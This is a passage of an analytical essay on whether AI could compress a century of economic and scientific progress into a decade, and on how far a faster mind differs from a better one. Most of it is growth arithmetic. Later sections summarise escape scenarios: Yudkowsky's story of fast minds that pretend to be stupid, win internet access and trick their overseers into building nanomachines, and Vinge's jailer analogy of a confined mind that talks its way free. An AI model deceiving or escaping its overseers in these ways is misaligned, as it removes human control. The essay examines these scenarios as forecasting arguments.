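| Industry | 6.3 years | about AD 2020 | 144 times |

In Hanson's model, the economy is still partway through a slow change from farming to industry, so it doesn't yet double every 6.3 years. To guess at the next mode, he assumes that the speed-up will resemble earlier ones. Dividing 6.3 years by the earlier factors, 246 and 144, gives doubling times of 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. These estimates are the source of the figure in Bostrom's book that another transition on the same scale would make the world economy double about every two weeks.

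The forecast is less precise than it looks, because it rests on two speed-ups. Hanson gets a third, which gives 2.1 weeks, by comparing the hunting economy with the growth of animal brains over the previous 550 million years. He also fitted a simple sum of four exponentials, which had an average error of 1.8%, against 1.7% for his preferred model. In that version, the industrial economy doubles every 15 years and follows an extra mode with a 58-year doubling time, and the next mode's doubling time could be anywhere from two and a half weeks to four years. Two models that fit the past almost equally well give forecasts that differ by up to a factor of about a hundred.

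The same reasoning gives poor results on timing. If the industrial mode had lasted for as many doublings of output as either of the two modes before it, the next mode would have begun in 1976 or 1996. The world economy also has not moved towards a 6.3-year doubling time since Hanson wrote. It was doubling about every 15 years then, and the doubling that ended in 2019 took 19 years.

In a later version, Hanson (2000) says that the record only "weakly suggests" a new mode with a doubling time in days. In *Testing My Growth Model*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, he forecasts a new mode within a century or so, with the economy doubling every month or faster, but admits that the data on early periods are poor. The idea of modes doesn't depend on the exact doubling time. In *A note on historical economic growth*, on the blog Cold Takes, the grant-maker Holden Karnofsky reasonably argues that the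 idea also survives Garfinkel's criticism. If growth has jumped before, it might jump again, and a smooth curve could give no warning.

### Slower than exponential

Data from rich countries since the Second World War are far better than data from antiquity, and some of them suggest that growth has been slower than exponential. Thomas Philippon argues in *Additive Growth* (2022) that total factor productivity grows by a roughly constant amount each year, not a constant percentage. In his account, new ideas add to the stock of knowledge instead of multiplying it. If each year adds 2% of today's level, productivity triples in a century, while its annual growth rate falls from 2% to 0.67%.

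A single straight line can't describe all of history, because this one reaches zero if we extend it back fifty years. Philippon therefore lets the yearly increment jump occasionally, when a major new technology arrives. Like Hanson's model, his is a staircase, but with straight lines instead of exponentials. It is also consistent with the steady percentage growth in American income per person, since income depends on machines and education as well as productivity.

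Charles Jones, whose idea production function appeared earlier, reaches a more pessimistic result in *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022). He asks what happens if population, and with it the number of researchers, shrinks for good. Take λ = 1, so that twice the researchers produce twice the growth, and let research effort fall at a rate η. If the initial growth rate is g, technology rises towards a ceiling of

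(1 + βg/η)^(1/β)

times its present level. Bloom and colleagues put β at about 3 for the American economy as a whole. With growth of 2% at the start and research effort falling by 1% a year, technology is only 1.7 times today's level after a century, and it never gets past 1.9 times. Even if ideas don't get harder to find at all, the ceiling is about 7.4 times. There are always some researchers left in this model, but they become so few that all their future discoveries add up to a limited amount.

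World population is still growing, and a larger share of people could go into research, so this decline may be a long way off. But the idea Kremer used, that more people produce faster growth, also implies that growth should slow if the population shrinks, unless something else can do the research.

### Could AI restore the broken link?

Davidson (2021) argues in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that it could. He defines explosive growth as gross world product (GWP) growing by more than 30% a year. At 30%, GWP doubles roughly every 2.6 years. Annual GWP growth first passed 0.03% around 5000 BC, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900, so reaching 30% would take another tenfold increase.

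Davidson describes most of history as a loop in which more ideas produced more output, more output supported more people, and more people had more ideas. In the leading economies, the demographic transition broke the link from output to people in about 1880. Growth then stopped accelerating, as the theory implies. In *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, Davidson attributes the steady exponential growth that followed to a growing number of researchers, which roughly offset the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

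AI could close the loop again, because an economy can build computers with its output much more readily than it can produce people. Suppose that output is A × K^0.4 × L^0.6, where K is capital and L is labour. With a fixed number of workers, doubling the capital raises output by only 32%, since the same people have to operate twice as many machines. If AI systems can do everything the workers do, they count as capital too. Doubling the capital then doubles output, and any improvement in technology comes on top. That brings back the kind of growth in Roodman's example, where output went from 1 to 4 to 36. (AI might also speed up research on AI itself, which is a narrower loop.)

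This is a much better argument than extending Roodman's curve to 2047, because it identifies a cause of past acceleration, explains why the acceleration stopped, and specifies what would have to change for it to resume. It also doesn't require an exact figure for the population of ancient Egypt. The argument depends on AI being able to replace people across nearly all work, in research as well as production.

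Many economists doubt that. Suppose people must still do a tenth of the work, in tasks where nothing can substitute for them. Even if AI does the other nine tenths instantly and for free, the same workforce can produce at most ten times as much. That would be an enormous gain, but growth would slow again afterward. In recent work on such "weak links", Jones and Christopher Tonetti find that automation speeds up growth, but gradually, over decades. Davidson lists limits to automation among the main objections to his view, along with the objection that 30% growth is far outside the historical record. The limits to automation seem the more serious objection, because 3% growth was once unprecedented too.

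The most comprehensive survey of economists that Davidson could find gave very little support to explosive growth. Every expert thought it 90% likely that average growth in output per person up to 2100 would be below 5% a year, and their mean estimate was 2.1%. But the survey included growth rates only for the twentieth century, left out the longer acceleration and AI, and had no question about explosive growth. The experts rated their own expertise at about 6 out of 10. Davidson concludes that explosive growth by 2100 is plausible but far from certain, and that stagnation is plausible too, because the number of researchers will probably grow more slowly as population growth falls.

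### The next century of progress

If a century of progress means a hundred years of compounding growth at 2%, it multiplies the starting level by 7.2. The curves disagree about how long that takes:

| Curve | Level after 100 years | Time to reach 7.2 times today's level |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinking research effort (Jones, with β = 3) | 1.7 | never |
| Linear (Philippon) | 3 | 312 years |
| Exponential | 7.2 | 100 years |
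| Hyperbolic, B = 0.55 (Roodman) | no value after year 91 | 60 years |
| Hyperbolic, B = 1 (Kremer) | no value after year 50 | 43 years |
| New growth mode, doubling every two weeks (Hanson) | depends on when it starts | under 6 weeks from its start |

All the rows except the last start from 2% growth today, so their results differ only because the curves have different shapes. Jones and Philippon describe technology, Kremer describes population, and Roodman and Hanson describe total output, so someone who extrapolates "progress" without naming the quantity can pick almost any row and find respectable data to support it.

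The two hyperbolas have no value a century from now, so they can't describe "the technology of a century from now." Growth would have to depart from these curves before then. One reason it would, Roodman points out, is that real inventions take time to spread, whereas his equations let output respond to them instantly. With delays, output could still become enormous, but it would stay finite.

### Physical ceilings

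Even ordinary exponential growth can't go on forever. In *This Can't Go On* (2021), Karnofsky calculates that 8,200 years of 2% annual growth would make the economy about 3 × 10^70 times its present size. Our galaxy probably contains fewer than 10^70 atoms, and nobody could get beyond it in that time, even at the speed of light. Each atom would therefore have to support several economies the size of today's world economy.

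It is hard to see how a single atom could become worth more than everything people now produce, even though value can grow without using more atoms, as when someone writes a better song. Energy would run short long before atoms did. The Earth receives roughly 9,000 times as much power from the sun as people use, so if energy use grew by 2% a year, it would exceed all of that sunlight in about 460 years. Output could keep growing for longer, but only if people got more and more value from each unit of energy.

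This doesn't rule out a sevenfold increase over the next century, but it matters much more for the faster curves. An economy that doubled every two weeks would reach Karnofsky's multiple in nine years, so if such growth ever began, it would have to end within that time.

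## What would a century of progress in a decade look like?

Before they ask anyone to imagine 2125, MacAskill and Moorhouse run the exercise on the past. They take everything people discovered, built and argued about between 1925 and 2025, and imagine that it all happened in the ten years after 1925. Each event moves to a tenth of its real distance from 1925, so something from 1965 lands in 1929. Here are some of their examples, along with a few others worked out in the same way:

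| Event | Actual date | Compressed date |
|---|---|---|
| First nonstop flight across the Pacific | October 1931 | September 1925 |
| Discovery of nuclear fission | December 1938 | May 1926 |
| Start of the Second World War | September 1939 | June 1926 |
| Atomic bombing of Hiroshima | August 1945 | January 1927 |
| Cuban Missile Crisis | October 1962 | October 1928 |
| First people on the Moon | July 1969 | June 1929 |
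| World Wide Web opens to the public | August 1991 | August 1931 |
| Release of ChatGPT | November 2022 | October 1934 |

On this calendar, the Second World War lasts about seven months. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926 and produces a usable bomb three months later. The number of transistors on a chip grows a millionfold in four years, doubling about every ten weeks. As the European empires break up, thirty new states write constitutions within a year.

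If events moved ten times faster, the Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours instead of thirteen days. President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum, and the Soviet officer Vasily Arkhipov would have less than an hour to talk his captain out of firing a nuclear torpedo. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if he and his colleagues had had to decide within 24 hours, they would have taken a quite different and much riskier course. This is one participant's recollection of one crisis.

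### Why the people have to stay slow

If everything sped up tenfold, including ships, letters and thoughts, history would turn out the same. Kennedy would have 20 minutes by the clock but would do over three hours of thinking in that time. Nobody living through the change could notice it. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, MacAskill says it is a philosophical question whether such a change is even possible.

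The compressed calendar is alarming only if the people in it still think at their normal speed. But if they do, it's unclear why the Cuban missile crisis would be over in 31 hours. It lasted thirteen days partly because ships took days to cross the Atlantic and the two governments took days to write to each other. Faster invention might have shortened some of those steps, but not all of them by a factor of ten.

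MacAskill and Moorhouse have a second version that avoids this problem. The technology of 1925 to 2025 arrives over the full hundred years, as it really did, but everyone is awake for only 1 hour and 40 minutes a day, a tenth of a waking day of 16 hours and 40 minutes. Voters, diplomats and judges therefore have a tenth of the time to deal with the same inventions. The effect is the same as speeding up technology tenfold, because what matters is how fast technology moves relative to people.

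Institutions have fixed schedules too. The FDA, the American drug regulator, has to announce its advisory meetings at least 15 days ahead, and it held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out. If progress were ten times faster, 15 days' notice would cover 150 days of progress at today's pace. A president's four-year term would cover forty years, and a doctor who had trained for ten years would start work with knowledge up to a century out of date.

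This version probably overstates the problem. An AI that could do research could also summarise reports, draft laws and explain new weapons to ministers, so people might get much more done in each waking hour. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that AI advisers might help a lot, but people would still have to make up their own minds. MacAskill also expects governments to hand work to AI more slowly than companies, because they worry about privacy, procurement and legitimacy. When his interviewer at 80,000 Hours asked whether Congress could sit around the clock in shifts, he doubted this would come close to making up the difference.

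New ideas would face the same limit. An AI might produce arguments as disruptive as those for atheism or communism once were, since doing so mostly takes thought. MacAskill concedes that such ideas would spread more slowly than AI could produce them, perhaps slowly enough to lose much of their effect.

### How much research would it take?

MacAskill and Moorhouse think that a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not if AI development continues without an agreement to slow it down. They base this on the idea production function, with λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4. Both values come from Bloom and colleagues' work on the American economy. (The β of about 3 in the previous section goes with λ = 1. With λ at 0.75, duplicated work accounts for some of the fall in researchers' productivity, so β is lower.)

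Research effort has grown by about 4% a year, so technology grows by 0.75 × 4% / 2.4 = 1.25% a year. A century of progress is a hundred years at that rate. To go ten times faster, MacAskill and Moorhouse reason as follows:

1. The growth rate depends on research effort to the power of 0.75. Making it ten times higher at once takes 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5 times as much effort.
2. Ideas now get harder to find ten times as quickly, so effort has to grow by 40% a year instead of 4%. Ten years of that multiply it by 29.
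3. Together, these make 21.5 × 29, or about 620 times the original effort by the end of the decade.

The true figure is somewhat higher, at about 1,090. Over an ordinary century, 4% annual growth multiplies research effort by 50. The compressed decade has to get through the same increasingly difficult discoveries, so the second step should also give 50 instead of 29. The gap comes from compounding once a year, which makes a big difference at 40%.

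Research effort is also unlikely to jump 21-fold overnight. If it instead grows at a constant rate from the first day, it has to grow by about 120% a year, or roughly 2,700-fold over the decade, to produce a century of progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate around 100% a year for this case, which is about 1,000-fold. Progress would also be concentrated late in the decade, with only about 22 years' worth in the first five years and the other 78 in the last five.

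Here is how these requirements compare with the growth in AI research effort that MacAskill and Moorhouse project:

| | Increase in research effort over ten years |
|---|---|
| Needed: immediate jump, then 40% a year | 620 times |
| Needed: immediate jump, then 48% a year | 1,090 times |
| Needed: steady growth of 120% a year | 2,700 times |
| Needed: with their allowance for experiments and equipment | 10,000 times |
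| Projected: conservative scenario | 10 million times |
| Projected: aggressive scenario | 100 trillion times |

Both projections start when AI systems contribute as much to research as all human researchers combined, which the two authors expect within twenty years. In the conservative scenario, training runs stop growing, algorithms become 10,000 times more efficient and the computing power for running AI grows 1,000-fold. They calculate that this would multiply technology by about 50, which is more than three hundred years of progress. In the aggressive scenario, AI also improves its own software.

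### Are the projections reasonable?

The projections extend trends from early 2025. The computing power developers used to train their largest models was growing about 4.5-fold a year, and better algorithms were making each unit of it about three times as effective each year. The computing power available for running models was growing about 2.5-fold a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse infer that the number of AI researchers companies could run, at a fixed level of ability, was growing about 25-fold a year.

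That 25 includes a factor of ten that comes from assuming that better training makes models cheaper to run in the same proportion. Prices support this. In late 2022, GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and less than three years later a better model cost about $0.04. But prices can also fall because companies accept lower profits. In a footnote, the two authors derive a less favourable ratio for language models, in which halving the running cost takes a fourfold improvement in training. With that ratio, the number of AI researchers grows about eightfold a year, and research effort in the conservative scenario increases 100,000 times instead of 10 million.

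The hardware trend has continued since. Revenue at Nvidia, which makes most AI chips, was 106% higher in the quarter to July 2026 than a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates* (2026). If a dollar buys 1.35 times as much computing power each year, as MacAskill and Moorhouse assume, buyers got about 2.8 times as much new computing power as a year earlier, slightly above their figure of 2.5.

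They cited a trend in which the length of task that AI systems could generally complete doubled every seven months, but AI systems have improved faster than they expected. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute estimated about four months using a stricter version of the measure. The figure of 4.5 for training is harder to check, because the estimates behind it are partly informal and, for 2022 to 2024, are compatible with anything from 1.5-fold to 11.8-fold growth a year.

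Two good years are weak evidence about the next ten, though. In the conservative scenario, the computing power for running AI grows 1,000-fold. If chips improve 1.35-fold a year, they would provide a factor of 20 over ten years, so spending on chips would have to rise 50-fold. Nvidia alone now sells chips at a rate of about $385 billion a year, and fifty times that is $19 trillion, roughly a sixth of current world output. Spending that much might be affordable if AI had already made the world much richer, or unnecessary if AI designed far better chips, but the scenario doesn't seem conservative.

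If spending on chips instead rises only tenfold, and we use the less favourable ratio for running costs, research effort grows about 20,000-fold. That is still twice the 10,000-fold increase required, whereas the published figures give a thousand times the requirement. A century of progress in a decade remains plausible on these numbers, but it is less certain than the projected 10-million-fold increase suggests. A 10,000-fold increase also may not be enough to make up for slow experiments.

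### What is a century worth?

Growth of 1.25% a year multiplies productivity by about 3.5 over a century. That seems far too low for the century that brought antibiotics, jet aircraft, the contraceptive pill, nuclear weapons and the internet. Someone in 1925 with 3.5 times the average income could have bought a larger house and a better car, but nobody could buy penicillin at any price, and President Coolidge's teenage son had died the year before from an infected blister.

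Much of the difference comes from how statisticians measure growth. To separate higher output from higher prices, they compare the prices of goods and services sold in both years. A new drug enters that comparison only once it has a price, so the figures mostly miss the gain from having it at all. Productivity is also an average over the whole economy, including haircuts and primary schooling, which a century of invention changed much less.

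The economist Philip Trammell argues that gross domestic product (GDP) is not closely correlated with an ideal index of technological progress. He thinks people overlook this because GDP tracks prosperity well in the usual comparisons, such as between rich and poor countries today. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that he and his colleagues set GDP aside for similar reasons. In principle, people could spend nearly all their money on live musicians while industry grew enormously.

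The amount of progress in a century also depends on the measure. A participant in Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate about AI and explosive growth, uses income per person, which grew by about 2% a year in the twentieth century. Growth of 20% a year for ten years would amount to about 90 years of progress at that rate, enough to go from covered wagons to rocket ships. A full century of 2% growth multiplies income per person by 7.2, twice the figure for productivity.

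People have lived through growth on roughly this scale. China's economy grew 10% a year in its fastest period, a rate that multiplies output 3.5-fold in thirteen years. That was disruptive, but nobody had to cope with a hundred years of unfamiliar inventions, because China was largely adopting technology that already existed elsewhere. A forecast of 3.5-fold growth in a decade could therefore describe a boom much like China's or a much stranger decade of new inventions.

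MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the idea with a list of inventions and defend it with an equation for productivity. They also argue that a century's worth of progress could happen without any advance in medicine if fields such as mathematics and computer science moved fast enough. That may be true, but a reader who has just pictured the Moon landing and the atomic bomb would expect a different kind of progress.

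It is also unclear how much progress people would make by 2125 without AI. The equation assumes that research effort keeps growing by 4% a year, which makes it 50 times larger by then. The world has roughly ten million researchers now, so this would take about half a billion, or fewer if each had far more resources. That seems unlikely as population growth slows. MacAskill himself doubts that the next century would be as impressive as the last without AI. He points out that the comparison already allows for ideas getting harder to find, since the benchmark is only what people would have achieved by 2125. That's right, but if they would have achieved less, "a century in a decade" is also a smaller claim.

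### Amodei's compressed twenty-first century

Dario Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* applies time compression to biology and medicine. Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic and used to work in biology, imagines an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and runs as millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. In the five to ten years after it arrives, he expects biology and medicine to make the progress that human biologists would have made in 50 to 100 years. He calls this the "compressed 21st century".

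The tenfold speed-up comes from his view of how biology advances. He thinks about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or changing living things, accounts for more than half of all progress. A few researchers make these discoveries, often more than one each, which suggests talent matters more than luck. Many of the discoveries could have come sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

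That is decent evidence that better researchers would help, though hindsight makes the example look stronger. Biologists in the 1980s knew about many odd features of bacteria, and most never led to anything. A cleverer researcher would have needed some way to tell which one was worth studying for 25 years.

Amodei asks what people could do in a century without AI because that is easier to estimate than what a powerful AI could do. We can look at what medicine achieved in the twentieth century, extend the trends of the last two decades, or ask what ten more discoveries like CRISPR would make possible. His answers, unlike "the technology of 2125", are specific enough to check. They include preventing nearly all infectious disease, eliminating most cancer and doubling the human lifespan.

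Amodei says cancer death rates have fallen by about 2% a year for decades, and he thinks a reduction of 95% or more is possible. At 2% a year, the death rate would fall by 87% in 100 years and take about 148 years to fall by 95%. Fifty years of progress, the lower end of his range, would reduce it by only 64%. His forecast therefore requires more progress against cancer than a century at the recent rate would bring, and requires it within about a decade.

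Amodei's forecast that another century of progress should raise life expectancy to 150 depends on treating the twentieth century's rise, from about 40 to about 75, as close to a doubling. Adding another 35 years instead would bring it to only 110. Most of the earlier gain came from preventing early deaths, especially among children, and can't be repeated. Amodei acknowledges that the next doubling would have to come from slowing ageing itself. He points to experiments in which drugs extended the maximum lifespan of rats by 25–50%, which are better evidence for his forecast than the historical trend.

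### A hundred years in one, or a thousand in ten

Amodei is very sceptical that biology could make 100 years of progress in one year. He is nonetheless open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years, though he admits this may sound absurd. These views look inconsistent, since 1,000 years in ten is also an average of 100 per year.

The two claims are consistent if each discovery takes a minimum amount of time but many can proceed at once. Suppose every major advance needs three consecutive year-long rounds of experiments. No advance would be finished in the first year, however many researchers there were, but a thousand teams could finish a thousand advances by the end of the third. Progress therefore grows more than proportionally with the length of the period, because the initial wait takes up a smaller share of it.

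This works only if most discoveries don't depend on one another. If each advance needs the one before it, ten years leave time for only three, however many teams there are. Amodei thinks that many discoveries in biology, perhaps most, are independent. Independence is more plausible for the next fifty years of discoveries than for the next thousand years of them, since discoveries in 2900 would presumably build on tools from 2800.

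MacAskill also takes seriously the possibility of 1,000 years of progress in a decade. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he compares it to a medieval king having to replace his bows and arrows with atomic weapons to face a country he has never heard of. A couple of months earlier, the king also learned that his god doesn't exist and that he is descended from apes.

### Why would AI stop at the level of a Nobel Prize winner?

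Amodei describes AI that is better than the best human scientists, but he doesn't forecast it getting much better over the following decade. If millions of copies can transform biology in ten years, they can presumably also work on AI. By the end of the decade, the systems doing the research might be as far beyond a Nobel Prize winner as the winner is beyond a schoolchild. A forecast that lists only what human biologists would have discovered anyway could then be far too modest.

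Amodei replies in a footnote that AI will probably help to build better AI, but that this will matter less than people expect, because extra intelligence helps less and less once something else is limiting progress. For example, small errors in measuring a chaotic system such as the weather grow exponentially, so even an enormous increase in computing power lets us predict it only slightly further ahead.

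The reply is convincing for problems of that kind, but it conflicts with his expectation that intelligence will find ways around many of the obstacles over time, for example by learning from cells in a dish what now takes experiments on live animals. A much greater intellect should find more of these shortcuts, and find them sooner. His forecast holds only if the benefits of extra intelligence run out not far above the level of the best humans. He gives good reasons to think they run out at some level, but no reason to think it is that one.

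In another footnote, Amodei says that a fairly tame decade would be good, since the pace he describes is probably close to the most that society can absorb without extreme turbulence. That is a reason people might want to slow AI down, and they might succeed. MacAskill considers deliberate restraint one of the best reasons to expect slower progress, and notes that scientists have long been able to clone humans but haven't. But he expects the pressure to abandon restraint to build as faster growth becomes easier and more countries gain the means to pursue it.

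## What does imagining a faster mind tell us about a better one?

Amodei gives figures for how many copies of his AI there would be and how fast they would run, but for its intelligence he gives only a minimum, above that of a Nobel Prize winner. Similarly, most people who describe superintelligence keep the mind human, or nearly so, and change how fast it runs or how many minds there are, because quality of thought has no units. We can work out how much a person could do with ten thousand times as many hours. But as *Superintelligence 5* points out, it isn't obvious how to multiply the quality of someone's thinking by a given factor, since there are several ways to improve it.

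### The falling teacup

Bostrom's emulation, the computer copy of a human brain that writes a thesis in an afternoon, is the simplest case. It has one person's talents and blind spots and differs only in speed. In the passage Milan quotes, Bostrom also imagines it running a million times faster than a brain, so that it could do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. Eight hours at that speed equal 8 million hours, or about 913 years, so his figure is nearly right. His figure is too low if we compare the emulation with scholars who sleep and take weekends off, because 8 million hours is 4,000 years of work at 2,000 working hours a year.

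The outside world would hardly seem to move to a mind that fast. In Bostrom's example, the emulation runs at ten thousand times human speed and watches a friend's dropped teacup fall for several hours, long enough to order a replacement, read a couple of scientific papers and take a nap. This is a slight exaggeration, since a cup falls one metre in about 0.45 seconds, which the emulation would experience as 75 minutes. Conversation would be harder to bear, because a five-second sentence would seem to last almost 14 hours. Bostrom suggests that a fast mind might cope partly by being very small, or by living in a virtual world.

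Bostrom thinks such speeds are possible because electronic components work about ten million times faster than neurons and can communicate about two million times faster. But today's AI systems already have those components, and they don't think ten million times faster than people. Amodei bases his figure of 10 to 100 times on the systems of 2024, which could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps 20. He adds that larger models run more slowly, better chips run them faster, and so far the two effects have roughly cancelled out. So developers have mostly used faster chips to run better models, not quicker ones. This is close to the opposite of Bostrom's emulation, which gets faster without getting any better.

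### Half a billion years in three days

In Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008), humanity represents the fast mind. Stars across the galaxy begin to brighten or dim, one every second, in a pattern that makes sense only from Earth. Each change carries one bit of information. The flickering stops after 4,194,304 bits, or about a month and a half, and starts again ten years later.

The bits form grids, like the frames of a film, and scientists have a decade to study each one. They work out that the frames show objects in a universe with five dimensions, and they start to guess its laws. The third frame forces a major revision, the fourth adds little, and the fifth looks almost exactly as they expected. Over the following millennia, people realise that the senders are rather dim aliens and that our universe is probably a simulation on an alien computer. Humans pretend to be stupid,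 talk the aliens into giving them internet access, and trick one of them into mixing some vials that produce tiny machines. Three days have passed for the aliens since they began speaking to us, and half a billion years for humanity, which makes people about 60 billion times faster.

Yudkowsky mainly argues that there is a limit to how much anyone can deduce from a small amount of data, but that people fall far short of it. One extra bit can be expected to eliminate at most half of the remaining possibilities, so 20 bits could single out one possibility in a million. One frame in the story has over four million bits, although many are redundant. He claims that a superintelligence with a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple.

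He means only that it would consider the theory, perhaps as a less likely rival to Newton's. For an apple falling on Earth, the two theories' predictions differ by about one part in a billion, which no webcam could detect. A mind that thinks long enough about three frames can come up with the right hypothesis, but it would still need better data to confirm it.

The story also changes much more than speed. The average IQ in its world is 140, potential Einsteins are one in a thousand instead of one in a million, and the aliens' Einsteins may be no better than human undergraduates. Most people wait in frozen storage while successive crews of nine geniuses carry out a secret plan for longer than animals have lived on land. No human society has ever coordinated anything like that. At the end, the narrator attributes humanity's success to being smarter as well as faster, so readers can't tell how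 much speed alone would have achieved.

### Nations of geniuses

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, uses a more modest version in *The Problem*, its case against building superintelligence. MIRI describes a small nation of brilliant human scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times normal speed. It calls this a minimum, because computers could run faster still and digital minds could also think and communicate better. MIRI calculates that such a superintelligence would make an extra two hundred years of scientific progress every week.

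A week at that speed is 192 years of thinking, but it may produce less than 192 years of progress, because the world's progress in an ordinary year comes from roughly ten million researchers and a small nation would have far fewer. The scientists MIRI imagines are brilliant and never sleep, which makes up for some of the difference. MIRI also accepts that waiting for tests would slow them down.

Amodei calls his version a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Each copy of the AI can use whatever a person working from home can, including text, video, a keyboard and the internet. It can work alone on a task for weeks. It has no body, but it can operate laboratory equipment or tell people which experiments to run. The copies can work separately or in teams, perhaps with some trained for particular jobs.

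In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei asks readers to take the country literally. They are to imagine that around 2027, 50 million people appear somewhere in the world, each much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, statesman or technologist, and that a national security adviser has to decide how worried to be. He says that AI systems can operate hundreds of times faster than people, but gives the country only ten actions for every one of ours. At ten times human speed, 50 million geniuses do as much thinking as 500 million working at normal speed, while at two hundred times they do as much as 10 billion, more than the number of people alive.

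| | Speed | Number | Quality | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's emulation | 10,000 or 1 million times human | One | One human mind | None needed |
| *That Alien Message* | About 60 billion times | All of humanity, later crews of nine | Human, with an average IQ of 140 | One plan for half a billion years |
| MIRI | 10,000 times | A small nation | Brilliant human scientists | Not specified |
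| Amodei, 2024 | 10 to 100 times | Millions | Better than a Nobel Prize winner | Separate work or human-style teams |
| Amodei, 2026 | 10 times, or "hundreds" | 50 million | Much better than any Nobel Prize winner | A country |

Speed varies by a factor of billions in this table, while quality stays within the human range or somewhere above it. Amodei imagines minds that go furthest beyond the best humans, but even he describes people who are very good at the things people do.

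It's also unclear how much a country gains from having more geniuses. One commenter on *Superintelligence 5* points out that Athens in the fourth century BC had perhaps a few hundred intellectuals and still produced Aristotle, while today's far larger number of trained composers hasn't produced a thousand Mozarts. Using four lists of important advances, he found that advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, about as much as the number of scientists probably rose. He blames poor organisation, since scientists can't read or even notice most of one another's work.

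A physicist replied that the problems had got harder. The discoverers of graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, won a Nobel Prize for work that needed little more than a sample, a few wires and some low-temperature measurements. A few years later, a publishable experiment required a flawless stack of several materials with wires in exact positions. Copies of one AI that share memories and goals could do far better than a human country of the same size if organisation is the problem, but harder problems would slow them down too. The lists can't show which explanation is right, because the people who compile them choose what counts as important, as they did for Kurzweil's milestones.

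### A thousand years of a dog's thinking

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium, the mathematician and science fiction writer Vinge (1993) had already questioned how much anyone could learn from a faster mind. He called a speeded-up human mind "weak superhumanity" and contrasted it with "strong superhumanity", which would be different in kind. He suggested imagining a dog's mind that ran enormously fast, and asked whether a thousand years of "doggy living" would ever produce one human insight. He thought most speculation about superintelligence assumed the weak form, and that people would make better guesses by thinking about the strong form.

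How worrying this is depends on why the dog fails. A dog can't write anything down or explain an idea to another dog. After a thousand years it would know a great deal about smells, but very little of what it learned would build on anything earlier. People can record a result, check it and start from there the next day. Perhaps gaining this ability was a threshold that a species crosses only once, after which more time keeps producing more insight. Or we may lack other abilities as completely as dogs lack algebra, without knowing what they are.

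In one narrow sense, enough time lets a person do anything a computer can, because a person can follow instructions with pencil and paper. Suppose an AI performs a trillion steps of arithmetic for each word it writes. A person doing one step a second would take about 32,000 years per word, and Bostrom's emulation, running a million times faster, would take about twelve days. Both would eventually write exactly what the AI writes without needing to understand any of it, because the ability would belong to the procedure they were following.

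Vinge's own paper suggests one reply to his question. To argue that nobody could safely confine even a weakly superhuman mind, he asks readers to imagine being locked in their homes by jailers who think a million times more slowly. Ten years of a prisoner's planning would take about five minutes of the jailers' time. Given several years to think, a prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would also set them free. If a merely fast mind is that hard to contain, one that is equally fast and also better should be at least as hard to contain. MIRI likewise uses its nation of scientists as a lower bound.

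The lower bound holds only if the superintelligence is that fast. A quality superintelligence need not be faster than a human mind. A single system that outthought every person on every subject, but at the speed of ordinary conversation, might still produce less than a nation that does 192 years of work a week. MIRI reasonably expects great speed because computers already write prose and code far faster than people do. But at Amodei's figure of 10 to 100 times human speed, a week would equal between ten weeks and two years of human work rather than 192 years.

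A lower bound also doesn't show how far above it a superintelligence would be. MIRI expects a large gap partly because of speed, but some of its reasons concern the quality of thought. People are bad at mental arithmetic, which is basic to science. Evolution couldn't easily give us bigger brains because a wider birth canal makes walking harder, whereas developers can often connect more chips. In Go, computers went within a year from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. Progress in Go may be unusually fast because it is a closed game with fixed rules, but the programs didn't stop at the level of the best people.

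Vinge hints at another reply when he says that we might see something different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind before speeding it up. A dog can't do the rewiring, but fast human minds might, and Bostrom thinks that any form of superintelligence could eventually build the others. Even so, imagining fast human minds would tell us very little about any new kind of mind they built.

Speed and quality may also be harder to separate than the dog example suggests. Vinge describes the human advantage over other animals partly as speed. Animals mostly solve new problems no faster than natural selection does, whereas people can try out ideas in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Someone who measured only how quickly new solutions appeared would see an enormous acceleration when humans arrived, although neurons had not sped up. A superintelligence's rapid results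 could likewise come from better thinking rather than faster thinking, and outside observers might be unable to tell which.

### Is there a ladder of minds?

The dog analogy puts dogs, people and superintelligences on successive rungs of a ladder. Kelly, the writer who argued with Kurzweil over the milestone charts, denies that this ladder exists. In a 2017 essay, he calls superhuman AI a myth and asks how anyone would rank animals as different as a parrot, an octopus and a blue whale by intelligence. He says a squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do. He sees each mind as a mixture of many abilities, so he thinks "smarter than humans" has no meaning. He expects AI to differ from us as aeroplanes differ from birds.

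We can compare two minds without a single scale, though, if one of them is better at everything. Bostrom's definition and Yudkowsky's grades both compare minds field by field, so they don't need an overall score, but they do need one system that leads in nearly every field. Kelly thinks that's impossible too. He argues that engineers always face trade-offs, so a general-purpose mind will lose to specialised ones at their specialities. Machines as a group can outrun, outlift and outcut us, but no single machine beats an average person at every physical task.

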